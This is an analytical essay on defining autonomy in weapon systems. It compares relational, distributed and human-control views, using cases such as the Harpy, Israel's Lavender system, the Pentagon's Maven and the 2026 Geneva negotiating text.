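The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016) that the weapons that cause legal difficulty are those that people program to "make decisions" regulated by law. By this McFarland means only that the computer starts an action according to its program and not on an operator's command. In McFarland's view, control of the decision and responsibility for it move from the people who traditionally made it to the people who develop and deploy the system.

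Suppose that the officer at a ship's gun normally judges whether an approaching object is a missile or an airliner. When nobody is watching, the gun instead applies a rule about speed, height and course. An engineer wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier, and the captain chose to rely on it that night. On this account, the joint system still includes people when the room is empty, but they are the engineer and the captain, who did their part earlier, rather than the officer.

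Responsibility may not move as smoothly as control. The engineer decided how the gun would treat every object of a certain kind but knew nothing about this one, and the captain, who knew these waters, perhaps didn't know the details of the rule. Neither saw this object on the screen, as the officer would have. The law of war is also written mainly for people who plan and carry out attacks, so it applies awkwardly to a programmer in peacetime. McFarland and Tim McCormack had already examined in a 2014 article whether developers could be liable for war crimes. McFarland suggests that humanitarian law may be limited in how well it can regulate the changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons.

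In a separate piece, *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues that the law does not specify an amount of human intervention, but that personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally have in the operation. The amount required will therefore vary with the operation, even if the weapon stays the same.

### A relation with five terms

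These accounts suggest treating autonomy as a relation, like distance. One could write it as A(M, T, S, E, P), meaning the extent to which machine M carries out task T without direction from supervisor S, in environment E, over period P. Without one of these terms, the question "How autonomous is this machine?" may have no definite answer, just as "How far is Paris?" has none without a starting point.

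When people describe a weapon as autonomous, the detail they most often forget to specify is the period of time they mean. Almost any homing missile steers without human direction in the last second of its flight, but no weapon operates for a year without people to fuel it, repair it and decide where to send it.

Some of the same terms appear in the work of people who want to restrict these weapons. In 2018 the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* named the time a weapon operates, the area it can move over, its task and its surroundings as factors in an ethical assessment, but gave most weight to the type of target. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon is much like the Pentagon's, so it is not relational, but the ICRC's concerns partly are. The ICRC (2026) reported in March that forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships,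 in places without civilians and often under supervision. It warned that armed forces are loosening the limits on where, and against what, they may use such weapons. They can do this without changing the weapons' software.

### One missile and two areas of sea

A calculation shows how much factors other than the machine can matter. Suppose an anti-ship missile locks on after launch and can't tell its intended target from other ships. The target is somewhere in the search area, and other ships are scattered at random around it, averaging 0.001 per square kilometre. Multiplying density by area gives an average of 0.05 other ships in a search area of 50 square kilometres and 5 in one of 5,000 square kilometres.

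If the ships' positions are independent, the number of unintended ships follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is e^(−λ). If the missile is also equally likely to attack any ship in the area, it picks the intended one with probability 1/(N + 1) when N unintended ships are present. Averaged over N, this probability is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

| | 50 km² | 5,000 km² |
|---|---|---|
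| Unintended ships, on average | 0.05 | 5 |
| Chance that there are none | 95% | 0.7% |
| Chance that the missile picks the intended ship | 98% | 20% |

The missile is the same in both columns. The crew's choice almost always determines which ship it attacks in the smaller area, but the seeker usually selects the ship in the larger one. On the joint view, the missile is therefore more autonomous at selecting a target in the larger area.

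A crew could slip from one column to the other by acting on old information. Eight minutes after a scout last saw a ship travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, the ship may be anywhere within about 4 kilometres of that position, an area of 50 square kilometres. After 80 minutes, the area is 5,000 square kilometres, a hundred times as large.

Defenders of the machine view can reply that the missile must have been able to search 5,000 square kilometres all along. Most missiles, like the HARM, lack the endurance for this, so the machine limits which relations between human and machine are possible. But some have had enough, and Scharre and Horowitz mention an anti-ship Tomahawk, which the United States had in the 1980s, that could loiter while it looked for a target. A commander who knew that such a missile could hunt for ships would still not know whether, on a given day, it was hunting or flying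 at a ship that somebody had just found.

This reply also fails if the sea gets more crowded. In a busy strait with 0.1 ships per square kilometre, even the small search area holds 5 unintended ships on average. The missile searches no further than before and uses no extra ability, but the seeker again does most of the choosing. Whether this makes the missile less reliable or more autonomous seems to depend on what the crew knew. If they thought the strait was empty, they chose a ship and the missile made a mistake. If they knew it was full of ships and fired anyway, they left the choice to the seeker.

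Real weapons show the same contrast. The Zaunkönig torpedo, also called the Wren, ran straight for 400 metres and then steered using two underwater microphones. Submarine crews found a ship before firing, because a torpedo launched into the open sea without a target would have been wasted. The Harpy's operators, by contrast, choose a region and a type of radar and leave the weapon to find and attack a target.

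The encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes, falls between these two. Russia and China have one, the PMK-2. Its torpedo can be much like one that a submarine fires, but no one has chosen the ship, and Scharre and Horowitz conclude that the mine in effect selects its own target. On the joint view, the capsule has replaced the submarine's crew, so the torpedo has become more autonomous. On the machine view, the torpedo and capsule together make a new weapon with a new capability. Both descriptions fit, and both depend on looking at more than the torpedo.

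### Whether anything is fully autonomous

The Defense Science Board wanted commanders to understand that people supervise all systems "to some degree". Taken literally, this makes full autonomy impossible by definition. People design every weapon and switch it on, so if that counts as supervision, the Harpy is supervised too. Supervision in this sense doesn't help in deciding which weapons to restrict, because every weapon has it.

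The standard also suited the report's aim of speeding up adoption. The Board complained that images of computers taking "uncontrolled action" were holding autonomy back, and that talk of levels made such fears worse. Officers who learned that no system was fully autonomous would presumably worry less. In 2016 the Board urged adoption more strongly, saying that the Pentagon "must accelerate its exploitation of autonomy". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that this second study did not consider catastrophic failures in depth.

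The Board's motive doesn't show that it was wrong, and it did more than promote autonomy. In 2012 it linked badly designed automation to deaths from friendly fire, citing a study of the Patriot missile system among other work, and called for new testing methods. Like the Board, the Danish brigadier general Henrik Sommer wrote that truly autonomous systems do not exist outside science fiction, in his preface to Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers.

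A better reply is that the joint view doesn't need the Board's claim that no system is fully autonomous. A system can be fully autonomous for a given task over a given period. Nobody directs the Harpy as it chooses a radar in the hours after launch. The relation then has no supervisor, which is full autonomy in the sense that matters for a weapon. The Board's claim holds over the weapon's whole life, from design to disposal, but not from launch to impact.

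The Board's comparison with people supports the same conclusion. It wrote that there are no fully autonomous soldiers either, which is true, since soldiers have orders and superiors. But a soldier alone on patrol may still have to choose whom to shoot, and nobody would say the soldier didn't choose because a general exists. Distant supervisors can still hand over particular decisions. The objection therefore refutes the Board's slogan but not the joint view.

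### What a tester can certify

The other, more practical objection is that testers need something stable to test. If the same missile is semi-autonomous in an empty sea but autonomous in a crowded strait, it is unclear which label should go on its certificate.

The Board itself seems to have felt this difficulty. It warned against treating autonomy as "a widget or discrete component". Yet it also advised the armed services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, much as one buys a component, and to own the source code so that any contractor could upgrade it. The Board could answer that the software is separable, but that how much autonomy it produces depends on how people use it. Even so, officials who sign contracts evidently need something they can identify on the machine's side.

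Proponents of the joint view can reply that the label changes but the rule behind it doesn't. In the missile example, the same formula gave very different results. If an authority will accept an average of at most 0.05 unintended ships in the search area, the largest permissible area is 0.05 divided by the density of shipping. That is 50 square kilometres at the original density and half a square kilometre in the busy strait. Testers could certify the missile within that limit, and a crew could check the limit before firing. The Defense Science Board asked for something similar in 2016, when it wrote that people must be able to tell whether a deployed system is working within its "envelope of competence".

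Such a certificate would require much more testing. The relation has four terms besides the machine, and five settings for each would give 625 combinations. Testers would have to sample these and hope that the untested ones were safe. They would also need troops to stay within the conditions tested, which recent history makes doubtful. In 2012 the Board found that no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it reached the field. It also found, with some admiration, that troops had used these systems in ways their designers never expected.

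Testers would still have to examine the machine alone, because the seeker's range, the flight time and the error rate all go into the calculation. They can measure those figures, but the supervisor is much harder to specify. In a trial, testers can time how quickly an officer presses the button, but the officer knows it is a trial and a target is coming. The certificate would have to hold for a different officer at four in the morning, after months without a target.

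## The view that autonomy is spread across people, software and institutions

On the distributed view, an officer at a ship's gun shares the decision to fire with the software, many other people and the institutions they work for. Someone drew up the roster that put the officer on watch at four in the morning. Others decided how long a watch should last, wrote the rule for distinguishing missiles from airliners and chose what the screen would show. No objective boundary separates the people who belong to the weapon system from those who don't.

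This view comes mainly from science and technology studies, a branch of social science that examines how people and technologies shape one another. Weber and Suchman (2016) applied the view to weapons in *Human–machine autonomies*, aiming to strengthen the case against automating them by "expanding the frame or unit of analysis". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, belongs to a group that campaigns for control of armed robots.

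### Where the system ends

Weber and Suchman begin with the Enlightenment tradition, which treated agency, the capacity to act, as something an individual has. The mid-twentieth-century founders of cybernetics, who studied feedback between machines and their surroundings, challenged this view, and so did some later roboticists. But according to the draft abstract that the blog post *Crossing the line* reproduces, both groups brought parts of the old view back when they designed supposedly autonomous machines.

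The two authors propose that agency results from how people and machines come together in practice. They draw on feminist theorists, including Karen Barad. In a talk on Barad's work, Suchman explained that separate things result from "cuts" that we take part in making in a web of relations. Calling the gun's computer "the machine" and the officer "the operator" is one such cut, and leaving out the engineer is another.

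The joint view also treats autonomy as a relation, but it starts with a list of parts. Someone has to settle what the machine includes and who supervises it before anyone can say how far it acts without that supervisor's direction. Weber and Suchman would not take this step for granted, because the choice of parts can determine the answer. Suppose that the officer has to approve every shot, and that the captain disciplined the last officer who held fire. Someone who studies only the officer and the computer will conclude that a person is in control, but may doubt it after taking the captain into account.

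A supporter of the joint view could add the captain to the list, much as McFarland added the engineer. In practice, the two views often differ only in how much they include. Even then, only the distributed view requires people to justify where they stop.

### What a lawful decision needs

Suchman (2016) made a more specific argument in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing to the treaty talks in Geneva in April 2016. The briefing compares what "self-directed" means for a person and for a machine. A soldier ordered to spare civilians has to work out who is a civilian in a particular place and moment. No order can specify that fully, and orders work because soldiers can fill in the rest. A machine can direct itself only if its designers have unambiguously specified the conditions under which it should act.

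Suchman argued that the law of war presupposes situational awareness, the military's term for a soldier's understanding of the circumstances in all their dimensions. The law's principle of distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as someone who isn't a combatant. A programmer can't turn that definition into a recognition algorithm. Tests don't solve the problem either. Suchman cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who pointed out in the 1980s that one can verify that software follows its specification without knowing whether the specification fits the situation.

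She concluded that autonomous weapons aimed at people break the law and that states should prohibit them. She excluded defensive weapons that respond to clear signals from an unmanned device, so her argument mostly doesn't apply to the ship's gun.

Part of the argument is out of date. Suchman saw no progress in giving machines situational awareness, and repeated this in her chapter *Il/legal War* (2025). Today's language models routinely apply vague instructions to cases nobody listed beforehand, so it is no longer safe to assume software can't interpret a rule in context. But whether someone is a civilian often depends on facts that no sensor has recorded, and better software doesn't supply those.

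Her position also seems to contain a tension. She asks whether a machine has situational awareness, yet the same briefing says that autonomy is "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies". The two are consistent if the question is whether anyone or anything in the whole arrangement has enough understanding of the situation, and enough time, to tell a fighter from a civilian. Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee this.

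### Many hands on one decision

The political scientist Ingvild Bode applies the idea to military software in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). Bode argues that when people work with AI, agency becomes "distributed" between them, and that studying the person and the machine separately can't explain the result. Even the machine's share of agency has human origins, since people designed the machine and labelled the data it learned from.

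Bode places each practice on a spectrum, with more room for human agency at one end and for machine agency at the other. Software that gathers and displays data may leave most of the judgement to people, while software that predicts events or recommends a course of action can take over more of it. Factors that push a practice towards the machine end include too much data, too little time and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own reasoning. An officer who gives approval may then be "ornamental", in Bode's word.

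This spectrum looks similar to the levels of automation that the Defense Science Board wanted to abandon. Bode avoids the Board's main complaint by applying the spectrum to practices rather than vehicles, but she offers no way to measure where a practice falls on it.

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof reached a similar position by studying how armed forces choose targets. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that debates about control of the weapon often focus on too late a stage, because many of the decisions are made before launch. NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives, staff develop possible targets, and planners match targets to weapons. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Lawyers and intelligence officers also contribute to the process.

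A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, which analysts may have chosen days earlier. The pilot is in the loop by any ordinary description, but has less to do with the choice of target than those analysts do. This was already true before AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had the wrong address for a Yugoslav military agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

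### Lavender and the Gospel

Software that proposes targets for a person to approve is a good test of the distributed view. The weapon can be an ordinary bomb, and a human is formally in the loop.

The best-known case is Israel's. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said a system called Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. A related system, the Gospel, marked buildings. Early in the war, the officers said, they might spend about 20 seconds on one of Lavender's targets before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said the army knew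 the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

The army disputed this, saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. This contradicts the officers' account of what the software does. Both accounts of the checks could be true, since the army could require an independent check and officers short of time could still spend only 20 seconds on it.

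The software's speed also changed what the institution could ask for. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new machine produced 100 a day.

More evidence on the institution comes from *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), which argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, summarised the investigation in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026). Two days into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Told that these were the approved targets, he replied that he didn't care about targets and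 wanted buildings flattened. By the 35th day, the army had announced 15,000 targets.

If this account is right, the supply of approved targets was limiting the bombing, and the software removed that limit. Watching an officer at a screen wouldn't reveal this, which supports the distributed view. But the account doesn't show that the software caused the bombing, because a government that wanted 5,000 targets might have lowered its standards without AI.

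Legal critics also consider more than the officer's role. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site Netzpolitik, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis which concluded that Lavender violates the law of war. Suchman (2018) was much more concerned about the automated identification of people who fit "a specified and machine-readable profile" than about humanoid robots.

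### Maven and the school at Minab

The American counterpart is Maven, which has two main parts, neither of which fires weapons. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the first as a set of algorithms, trained on drone footage and other imagery, that detect objects such as vehicles. It describes the second, Palantir's Maven Smart System, as combining feeds from drones, radar and satellites in a single display.

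Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 342 a day.

This pace doesn't by itself prove that people approved targets blindly. Forty-three people working eight-hour shifts could have kept up, with one person spending an hour on each target. How carefully a military reviews its targets therefore depends a good deal on how many reviewers it budgets for.

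During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most surveillance was trained on his compound. Shabibi, drawing partly on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim.

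The commander made that decision, and nothing in the account suggests that the software recommended an attack. But without the software, the commander would have had no decision to make. A scale that records only who approves and who can veto leaves out the influence of directing someone's attention.

Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven made strikes less harmful. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still secret, so we can't conclude that the software caused the rise. But the rise does count against confident claims that the software has made targeting more precise.

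The other attack was much deadlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

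The value of a human review depends on whether the reviewer knows anything that the software doesn't. If the software and the reviewer would each wrongly accept 10% of bad sites, and their errors are independent, only 1% of bad sites get past both. If both rely on the same old satellite image, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the figure stays at 10%. A longer review wouldn't help much, because the reviewer would still be looking at the same image.

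Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. This is convenient, but it may remove sources that could have disagreed with one another. Since the Minab strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI check could catch errors like the one at Minab if it draws on newer or different data, but otherwise it will probably repeat them.

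### An ordinary bomb

A bomb that falls on the coordinates it receives isn't autonomous under any of the definitions so far. Can it still be part of an arrangement that decides by itself?

One way to test how much a person contributes to a decision is to ask what would have happened if nobody had consulted them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong, and the only women on the list are five of the wrong names. An officer who checks only the target's sex will remove those five and approve the other 95 mistakes. For the remaining 995 people, the result is the same as if the officer had not been there. An officer who investigates each name and catches 80 of the mistakes will approve 20. Both officers are in the loop and press the same button, but in the first arrangement the software has selected nearly everyone who dies.

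Saying that this arrangement selects targets "by itself" would still be an exaggeration, because people chose the data, the profile and the score at which a name goes on the list. That puts commanders in much the same position as the Harpy's operators, who don't choose the particular radar it attacks. The bomb doesn't select anything, but if the Harpy selects its own targets, so does this arrangement.

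Defenders of the machine view can reasonably reply that a Harpy attacks without an officer, whereas a target list leads to no attack unless an officer acts on it. That officer can still save a life by refusing, and some officers do refuse orders. Because software selects the targets but a person engages them, a definition that requires both functions to be automated seems to exclude this arrangement. A treaty based on such a definition could therefore leave unregulated a practice that shares the feature people most dislike in autonomous weapons, that no one has chosen the particular person who will die.

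### Finding something to regulate

Critics object that the law cannot regulate agency if it is spread across people, software and institutions, because legal duties must fall on someone and inspectors cannot put a seal on the relations among them.

Bode wants militaries to recognise that agency is distributed, map their practices along the spectrum, decide which are acceptable and write guidelines accordingly. She would worry less about machines that process data than about machines that nominate targets. The proposal is sensible, but it would leave militaries to judge their own practices.

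Suchman drew a sharper line in 2016, telling the Geneva meeting that automation comes in degrees but autonomy doesn't. In her view, a system becomes autonomous when its design no longer requires human control over target selection and engagement. The Pentagon could accept this design test on its own, and software that proposes targets would not count as autonomous under it, because someone has to approve each strike. But Suchman also required that a person be able to make "a deliberative judgment regarding the lawfulness of targets", and a 20-second check of someone's sex doesn't meet that condition. Her later chapter cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thinks that approving a target selected by a program is too little control.

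Regulators also manage other activities that have no single point of control. Air safety depends on manufacturers, airlines, mechanics, pilots and controllers, and each has separate legal duties. Lawmakers could write those duties without first deciding where the agency of a flight resides. Rules for targeting could similarly limit the age of the images that analysts use, set minimum numbers of reviewers, and require records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target. Records of rejections would help identify reviewers who exercise little judgment, as is probably true of one who has approved 5,000 targets and rejected none.

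The objection is more convincing when applied to treaties. A defence ministry can read its own logs, but it won't show them to a rival, and a rival couldn't easily tell whether they were genuine. The distributed view is therefore more useful for governing a state's own forces than for checking on a rival's.

### Who answers for it

The other worry is that if agency is spread widely, blame will be too, and nobody will bear enough of it to matter. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In *How (not) to talk about technology*, Leese and Hoijtink (2019) treat agency as a product of interaction and acknowledge that attributing some of it to technology raises the question of who is accountable. Bode accepts that international law needs humans who can be held responsible, and that distributed agency makes them harder to identify.

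But focusing blame on one person can also be unfair. Bode uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a process they barely controlled, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Petraeus may be right that a human made the final call at Minab, but an inquiry that ended there might punish an officer for trusting an image that others had failed to update.

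Weber and Suchman hold that human and machine agency are inseparable in practice, but they don't mean this to excuse anyone. In their abstract, they insist on "the necessity of delineating human agency and responsibility". In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman argues that this inseparability is why people need to put human deliberation back into decisions about life and death. Explaining how an attack happened is different from deciding who deserves punishment, so software can be part of the explanation without being a candidate for punishment.

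Blame also doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. If three officials each knowingly skip a check that would have saved the school, each can be fully responsible. Blame is harder to assign when nobody did anything very bad, as when one official cuts posts, another lets an image go out of date and a third trusts the software. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so all three might be careless without being guilty of one. The objection is strong in such cases, and the distributed view doesn't remove it.

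International law partly fills the gap by holding a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever member was at fault. A United Nations mission has found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved. Its findings were still unpublished in late October, and without them outsiders can't tell who had both the information and the authority to stop the strike.

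## The view that rules should specify human control instead of defining autonomy

Supporters of the human-control view don't have to decide whether a ship's gun becomes more autonomous when the officer in charge of it leaves. They can ask whether the captain should have let the officer leave. Governments would then have to agree only on what people must know, decide and be able to stop when they use force.

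### From a definition to a duty

The view grew out of the phrase "meaningful human control". Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* credits it to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and began using the phrase in 2013. At the time, campaigners had to say which machines they meant before anybody would discuss banning them, and every government had reason to prefer a definition that excluded its own weapons. Moyes's phrase let campaigners start with the human involvement an attack needs. If governments could specify that involvement, a weapon that made it impossible would break the rule, whether or not its maker called it autonomous.

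The argument then moved to duties: who has to know what about which target, and how long before the strike. Much of it concerns the word "meaningful", since hardly any government says it wants weapons under no human control. The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Its Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows the level of judgment to vary and doesn't oblige anyone to approve each target.

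Governments also disagree about whether control is a new duty or another name for duties that the law of war already imposes. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks moved human judgement and control from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", which would mean that a commander who obeys existing law has no further duties.

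### What control requires

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made an early attempt to say what the phrase means in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They named three components:

- The people using a weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and its users have trained with it, so that they can control it effectively.

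The three conditions don't require anyone to be able to stop the weapon after launch. The fighter pilot whose missile nobody can recall may meet all of them. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that started from how people use weapons today, so they could hardly have written one that most guided missiles would fail.

They do not specify in their list how much information is enough. They tie the amount to lawfulness, but the law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to check a target, and what is feasible depends on the time available. A commander who speeds up the work may therefore also lower the standard.

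The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven looked for conditions that would apply to any autonomous system, including cars. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they began with a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions:

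- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: one can trace what the system does back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Suppose the captain wants the ship's gun to destroy missiles and spare airliners. The gun tracks the captain's reasons if it holds fire when the object is an airliner but would have fired at a missile. A gun that reliably told the two apart with nobody at the console would track those reasons better than one that depended on a tired officer who approved everything. Control in this sense is therefore compatible with autonomy, and improving the machine could increase both.

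People who want a human to press the button may dislike that result, but it follows from the purpose of having a human press it. Tracking is hard to verify in practice, because an inspector would need to know how the system would behave in many situations that have never occurred. Tracing is too easy to show, because a ministry could name one official who has read the manual. The two conditions seem more useful for judging a set of rules than as rules for a crew to follow.

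*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which Vincent Boulanin and colleagues wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, is much closer to something a navy could use. It groups controls by what they act on:

- Controls on the weapon limit its types of target, how long it operates and over what area, and may add a fail-safe such as self-destruction.
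- Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Controls on the interaction let people supervise the weapon, step in and switch it off.

These controls can partly replace one another. The anti-ship missile in the earlier calculation picks a wrong ship about 80% of the time in the larger search area and about 2.5% of the time in the smaller one. Shrinking the search area would have the same effect as clearing the larger area until only one unintended ship remained per 100,000 square kilometres, or having a supervisor who could recognise and call off 97% of the wrong attacks.

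A smaller search area, an exclusion zone and a supervisor are not equally good safeguards, even if the arithmetic is the same for all three. The smaller search area still protects other ships if the radio fails. An exclusion zone works only if other captains know about it and obey it, and a supervisor needs a working link and enough time to act. A rule that required only supervision could therefore permit a more dangerous attack than a rule that only kept the search area small.

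### Different controls for different weapons

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini conclude that no single level of human control suits every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they start with the purposes of human control. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from causing a disaster, be someone the law can hold to account, and make the moral decision to take a life so that a machine doesn't.

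Amoroso and Tamburrini then use a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At one end, a person deliberates about a particular target before starting an attack. Further along, the person chooses from a list that software has proposed, approves a target that software has selected, or has a limited time to veto it. At the other end, no person is involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that, by default, a person should choose the target, with or without a list. Governments could agree on exceptions in which approval or a veto is enough, depending on the mission, the place and how well the weapon performs.

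A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open water is an obvious candidate for an exception. Consistent with this approach, the Dutch peace organisation PAX explains in *Increasing complexity* (2023) that older defensive systems have raised few legal and ethical concerns because they stay in one place, their users are beside them and their target profiles are simple. The users know roughly where the weapon will apply force and can switch it off if the surroundings change. If someone mounted the same gun on a driverless vehicle and sent it through a city, only the simple target profile would remain of those three features.

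Governments could lobby for additions to a list of exceptions, and most weapons have some use that their owners could call defensive. The strict default may also put off the states whose signatures matter most. It would cover any new kind of weapon until everyone agreed otherwise, which is cautious but gives a state that has just developed such a weapon little reason to join. Even so, the alternative is a single standard, which would probably be either too strict for a naval gun or too lax for a drone that hunts people.

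### Command in advance

Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher who works on military autonomy, proposes that people exercise authority before the weapon acts. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) draws on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient states what doctors may do if the patient later can't decide. Devitt suggests an "advance control directive" for weapons. Commanders would deliberate about what a system may do in a future situation, and their authorisation would make them responsible for what it did within those terms.

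The proposal is for situations in which human attention fails, because an engagement may be over before anyone can react or a weapon may wait so long that no operator could stay alert. A careful decision made a week earlier may then be worth more than a nominal one at the moment of firing. Commanders have also always given orders for times when they would be absent.

The medical comparison has limits. A doctor reading a patient's directive at the bedside can consider whether the patient had this case in mind. A weapon has nobody in the doctor's role, unless software does the interpreting. Patients also accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander accepts risks on behalf of whoever is in the area.

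Advance authority would also have to expire. Ships move after a scout has seen them, so a directive that was careful when the commander signed it could soon be reckless. A directive with a time limit, an area and a list of permitted targets looks much like the controls on the weapon in the 2020 list. The remaining dispute between command and control is whether somebody must be able to change their mind after launch.

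Türkiye has taken a position close to Devitt's. In September 2026 it read one of the Geneva clauses on human control as allowing autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and denied that control had to be constant or direct in every phase. Russia would leave more to governments. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control matters, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. Under that approach, a duty of human control wouldn't restrict governments very much.

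### Whether anyone can control AI-supported weapons

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that human control over autonomous weapons can be meaningful at all. *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021) argues that the technology shapes the judgement that is supposed to restrain it. An operator sees the world through an interface that has already sorted it into categories, works at the computer's pace and tends to trust its output. Because this changes how the operator thinks, putting a person into the system doesn't add an independent moral agent.

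Schwarz's argument fits well with the hurried checks that Israeli officers described for Lavender's targets, although an army could give its reviewers more time and other sources. The argument is most persuasive where the same software proposes the target, supplies the evidence and sets the pace. It is less persuasive for a ship's gun whose officer can compare the radar track with a list of scheduled flights.

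If Schwarz is right about a whole class of weapons, nobody can fulfil a duty to control them. Governments would then have to prohibit those weapons, or at least stop describing them as under human control. Treaty drafters should take that possibility seriously, because a duty that nobody can fulfil could do harm by letting a ministry describe its practices in official language instead of defending them.

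### The Geneva text, clause by clause

The elements that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 contain both a description of a weapon and a set of duties. The first four rows of the table quote paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. The other rows follow the chair's explanations and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which describes the July draft. Delegates amended parts of that draft in the final week.

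| Clause | What it describes |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | The machine |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The machine |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | The machine's possible effects |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | The machine's independence from its operator |
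| A "specific group of targets" | What personnel have decided |
| No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires | Use |
| Human judgement and control | Use |
| Legal review | A state's procedures |
| Testing in realistic and varied settings, and functions that are predictable and reliable enough | The machine in its surroundings |
| Use and effects that people can understand | The machine and its users |
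| Responsibility and accountability | People |

Paragraph 25 mostly follows the machine view. The chair, In den Bosch, told delegates that the capability wording also governs the manner of engagement, although "loss of life" sounds like an exception because whether an attack kills depends on who is present. A ship's gun that has only fired at uncrewed missiles would therefore seem to qualify under the paragraph if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft without its operator.

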